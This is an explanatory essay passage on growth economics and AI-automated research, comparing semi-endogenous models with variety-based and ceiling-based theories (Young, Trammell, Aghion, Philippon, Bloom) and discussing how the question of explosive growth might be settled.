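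The test is hard because people have already found the easy improvements to such an optimised program. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach. Agents first applied to a new problem may make rapid gains that soon run out, so rapid early progress would be poor evidence for a lasting acceleration.

The overall speed of AI progress is not a reliable sign either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of further progress. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models. It can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, just as an epidemic can start with a handful of cases. Progress can also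 be rapid while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying many more chips.

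## Theories in which more research does not speed up growth

The feedback loops in automated research all depend on a semi-endogenous model, in which extra research speeds up progress even though ideas get harder to find. In another family of growth models, which explains the same history, a larger research effort produces more kinds of products, but each product improves at the same rate as before.

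Both families of models address a puzzle that Charles Jones pointed out in 1995. The number of scientists and engineers in rich countries had risen several-fold over a few decades, but productivity growth had stayed the same or fallen. Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes the two families as the main approaches in current growth theory. But people who forecast the effects of AI, including Davidson, Epoch AI, and Trammell himself in his survey with Korinek, have almost always used semi-endogenous models. He thinks this is partly chance, since Jones, the main proponent of those models, has long been interested in AI.

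### Better products and more products

Suppose 1,000 researchers work on ten kinds of household appliance, with 100 on each, and every appliance gets 2% better each year. Then the population doubles, and so does the number of researchers. If firms use the extra researchers to develop ten new kinds of appliance, each kind still has 100 researchers and gets 2% better each year. People gain once from the wider choice, but growth does not speed up permanently.

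Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, took the idea for his model from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who studied the history of ships. Gilfillan noticed in 1935 that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. One book listed 18 methods of contraception, and another described 20 ways to do the job of James Watt's mechanism for guiding a piston rod. If all of these designs need further research, a larger research effort may only keep each of them improving at the old rate.

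In Young's model, output per person is proportional to

q × N^(1/(σ−1))

where q is the quality of the products, N is the number of products, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. A larger population means more customers, which attracts new firms with new products until each firm's sales are back at their old level. Each firm then has the same incentive to improve its product as before, so q grows at the same rate. N rises in proportion to the population. If σ is 5, doubling the population raises output per person by 19%, once.

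Hammond uses the same idea in his Foundation for American Innovation essay. A pizzeria can reinvest its revenue in making pizza more efficiently, but people eventually tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. He argues that increasing returns in a single firm therefore do not necessarily lead to increasing returns in the whole economy.

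These models also depend on a knife-edge condition, which weakens Hammond's objection that the case for explosive growth depends on one. Young acknowledges that market size has exactly zero effect on growth only in a special case. If customers care less about quality when they have more products to choose from, a larger market slows growth. If existing products lower the cost of inventing new ones enough, variety grows faster in a larger market, and a larger research effort again speeds up growth.

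### A ceiling on the speed of research

Adding researchers to a single product may bring very little extra progress. Trammell suggests that no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. In the extreme case, the growth rate of technology can approach a ceiling but never pass it.

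The effect of a ceiling on technology growth depends on whether people still do the production. If they do, output per person can grow no faster than technology, so a ceiling of 5% a year rules out explosive growth no matter how many automated researchers there are. If machines do the production too, growth still accelerates, but output grows at most double-exponentially, as in the models with exogenous technological progress.

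Young's model has no strict ceiling, but returns to research diminish very quickly because the investment needed for a product rises exponentially with the size of the improvement. The model does not specify how long a generation of products lasts. If a generation lasts 20 years, and σ is 5, and quality currently improves by 2% a year, then a tenfold increase in investment per product raises the rate to 4.4%, a thousandfold increase raises it to 7.3%, and a millionfold increase raises it to 10%. Returns would diminish less severely if generations were shorter.

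The ceiling may also rise as technology improves. Trammell and Korinek point out that automated researchers may work in parallel more easily than people, and that better hardware may make this easier still. If the ceiling starts at 5% and rises by 10% each time technology doubles, growth is hyperbolic again, but technology takes about 145 years to become infinite. If the ceiling levels off, growth is at most double-exponential. Nobody knows whether the ceiling is more likely to keep rising or to level off.

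Ceilings presumably also differ between fields. Forethought estimates that AI software already doubles in efficiency about every six months, so any ceiling there must be far above 5%. A low ceiling is more plausible for products that take a long time to test, such as drugs or power stations.

Product variety may also let growth exceed the double-exponential limit. In Young's equations, a greater variety of parts and materials makes production more efficient, so doubling the workforce more than doubles output. If machines replaced the workers, investment could expand the workforce. With σ at 5, output would be proportional to the number of machines raised to the power 1.25, even if quality never improved. Growth would then be hyperbolic if new products appeared without long delays. The limit therefore holds only if most new products give consumers more choice without making machines cheaper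 to build. This derivation goes beyond Young's paper, in which all workers are human.

### Faster innovation and shorter monopolies

Research may also stay slow because faster progress would make research unprofitable. A firm that invents a better product earns monopoly profits only until another firm improves on it, a process economists call creative destruction.

If the interest rate is i and a firm's chance of losing its monopoly is m a year, an innovation that earns a profit of π a year is worth

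π/(i + m)

Suppose an innovation costs as much as it earns in five years, and the interest rate is 5%. Investors break even when m is 15% a year, which means a monopoly lasts about seven years on average. If each innovation improves a product by 10%, the product gets 1.4% better each year. If innovations came faster than this, new ones would lose money.

A larger supply of researchers does not change this calculation unless it makes research cheaper relative to the profits. Trammell and Korinek note that in many models of this kind, capital is already the only input to research. Research in these models is therefore fully automated, yet growth does not explode, because innovations have to arrive slowly enough to recoup their costs.

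But automation would probably make research cheaper. If the cost of an innovation in the example fell from five years' profit to one, the product would improve by 9.5% a year. For it to improve by 30% a year, the cost would have to fall to about four months' profit. This limit also comes from how firms pay for research rather than from technology. A government could fund the research directly, and a firm that expected to also own the next version of its product would lose less by replacing the current one.

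Aghion and colleagues make a stronger claim in the appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, innovation has two stages. First, a general-purpose technology such as electricity appears as a by-product of using the previous one. Then human researchers invent a product that puts it to use, and the inventor has a monopoly until the next such product arrives. AI speeds up only the first stage. Inventors then lose their monopolies sooner, so fewer people go into research. Aghion and colleagues conclude that as the first stage becomes instantaneous, human research and economic growth both fall to zero.

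The published equations do not seem to support that conclusion. When the first stage takes no time, they reduce to an ordinary one-stage model, in which people still do research and the economy still grows. Partial automation can lower growth, but not to zero. For example, suppose the interest rate is 5% and each innovation raises productivity by 20%. With one choice of the other values, shortening the first stage from an average of five years to nothing lowers growth from 1.05% to 0.91% a year. The share of workers who do research while the economy waits for a new product falls from 16% to 10%. With other values, shortening the first stage raises growth.

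Aghion and colleagues also give two reasons why the effect might not occur. If machines do both stages, growth can be explosive again. If speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody would keep paying for it once human research on the second stage had almost stopped.

### Too many products

In *Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety*, the paper that his 2025 post summarises, Trammell found a more basic problem with models in which variety absorbs extra research. Almost all of these models imply that an economy could become enormously richer by making fewer kinds of products.

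The problem comes from combining two assumptions. The first is that each product improves at a constant percentage rate if a constant number of researchers work on it, so more researchers per product would mean faster growth. The second is that enough old products can make up for a lack of new ones. Under both assumptions, concentrating research on fewer products looks far better than spreading a growing research force over more of them, which might be necessary without the second assumption.

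Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, which all get 2% better each year. The table shows what would happen if the economy dropped some of the products and moved their researchers to the rest. It assumes that σ is 5 and that a product's rate of improvement is proportional to the number of researchers working on it.

| Products kept | Yearly growth | Immediate loss of output | Time to make up the loss |
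|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | none | |
| 50 | 4% | 16% | 9 years |
| 10 | 20% | 44% | 3 years |
| 1 | 200% | 68% | 7 months |

Even if σ were only 2, so that dropping half of the products halved output, the economy would make up the loss in 35 years and be richer from then on. The models usually treat products as points on a continuous range, which can shrink towards zero without reaching it. Taken literally, the models imply that output could become infinite in an arbitrarily short time.

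The gains remain very large without assuming a continuous range of products or instant movement of researchers between products, neither of which exists in a real economy. A later working paper, *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), estimates that permanently reducing product variety to early modern levels would be worth as much to people as a roughly 100-fold rise in output.

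Trammell finds this implausible, especially since any country, firm or philanthropic organisation could have tried it. He sees two possible responses, with opposite implications for automation.

One way to avoid the problem is to accept that research on a single product has severely diminishing returns, as in Young's model. Narrowing the range of products then gains little, and the ceiling described above limits automated research too. According to Trammell, Young's is the only model in the family that avoids the problem. *The Extreme Inefficiency* calls the assumption "empirically questionable" and adds that the assumption almost rules out an effect of population on growth from the start, which leaves little for the growing range of products to explain.

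The other response is that the economy really has been this inefficient. Each entrepreneur needs a new patent or trade secret, so researchers keep redeveloping products that already exist, and people get only a slightly better choice among similar products. Automated researchers that coordinated well enough to avoid this duplication could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago and machines could not build anything. Trammell considers this much less plausible than the first response.

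A third possibility is that people value variety more than the standard models assume. When a reader suggested that people want unique possessions, Trammell replied that products also multiply where few people care about self-expression, as with brands of pencils. People may instead want new products because they have enough of the old ones. Someone with plenty of pizza might not give up a new medicine for any amount of extra pizza. Trammell thinks such preferences could help explain why growth stays steady as the population rises, but a model based on them would need rather special assumptions to produce that result.

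### Productivity that rises by equal amounts

Philippon claims that productivity rises by a constant amount each year. This challenges accelerating growth in a different way, because it concerns the pattern of progress rather than how firms allocate research. According to Hammond's Foundation for American Innovation essay, Philippon finds only one change in this amount in the American data, after electricity spread. For the period before 1890, Philippon uses British output per person and finds two more changes, one between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. Hammond infers that AI might increase the yearly amount, but that the percentage growth rate would still tend to zero in the long run.

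That does not follow if machines do all the production. To derive what happens instead, suppose technology starts at A₀ and rises by b each year, while machines never wear out and make up the whole workforce. The stock of machines then grows at the rate

s(A₀ + bt)

The growth rate rises by sb each year, without limit. The percentage improvement in technology falls towards zero, but each machine still builds more new machines every year than it did the year before. After t years the stock is

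K(t) = K₀ · exp(sA₀t + sbt²/2)

which is slower than double-exponential growth but still accelerating.

The table compares economies in which the number of machines initially grows by 10% a year. In the last two columns, technology rises each year by 2% of its initial level. The last column adds a fixed factor, such as land, that earns 5% of income.

| Year | Technology fixed | Technology rises 2% a year | Technology rises by equal amounts | Equal amounts, with a fixed factor |
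|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 30 | 10% | 18% | 16% | 13% |
| 60 | 10% | 33% | 22% | 15% |
| 100 | 10% | 74% | 30% | 15% |
| 200 | 10% | 546% | 50% | 12.5% |

Without a fixed factor, equal yearly improvements in technology make the acceleration much slower but do not stop it. Output growth takes about 97 years to reach 30%, compared with 51 years when technology improves by 2% a year. If AI increased the yearly improvement fivefold, as Hammond's argument allows, growth would reach 30% in about 16 years.

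Philippon's claim that technology improves linearly is a much stronger objection to explosive growth when land is fixed. Growth peaks at about 15% after some 85 years, short of explosive growth, and then fades because the percentage improvement in technology becomes too small to offset the shortage of land. An economy with cheaper machines could start above 30%, but its growth would then slow down. Linear progress therefore rules out lasting acceleration only if returns to machines diminish, but even slightly diminishing returns are enough.

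Philippon's data also come from an economy in which people did the research. Even if the pattern has held for 130 years, it may not continue when the number of researchers can rise a thousandfold.

### What could settle the dispute

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tried to decide between the two families of theories by studying individual products as well as the whole economy. They found that research effort had to keep rising to keep even a single product improving steadily. If a growing range of products were the only reason extra researchers had not sped up growth, steady research on each product would have been enough.

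In the model in *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2025), ideas get harder to find for each product, and firms eventually run out of ways to improve it. But new firms introduce technologies with plenty of room for improvement, so growth in the economy as a whole stays constant. Steadily falling research productivity for one product therefore does not show that the economy needs ever more researchers to keep growing. Semiconductors might follow this pattern if something else eventually replaced them.

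A ceiling on parallel research also makes falling research productivity harder to interpret. Suppose the number of researchers working on a product triples over thirty years while the product keeps improving at the same rate. Ideas may have become three times as hard to find, or the extra researchers may have contributed almost nothing. Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio of the two exponents, λ and β, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

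A sudden change in research effort would be more informative than a gradual one, because ideas would not have time to become much harder to find. If research on a product tripled within a year, a semi-endogenous model with λ near 1 predicts that progress would almost triple at first and then slow down, whereas a model with a low ceiling predicts that progress would hardly change. Automated research could provide this test if it reached some fields much earlier than others, although researchers would have to allow for shortages of computing power and laboratory equipment.

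Population trends could also test these theories, but more slowly. If the number of researchers stops growing before machines take over much of their work, semi-endogenous models predict that growth in output per person will gradually fade, while the rival models predict that it will continue. Official statistics may obscure the result because they weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, gives an example in which new products cause measured growth to slow while the economy's capacity to produce accelerates.

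For now, Trammell attributes most of the long decline in research productivity to ideas getting harder to find. He gives the rival family of theories some weight because many growth theorists accept it. But he suspects that the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests, since economists who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 have less reason to keep writing about it.
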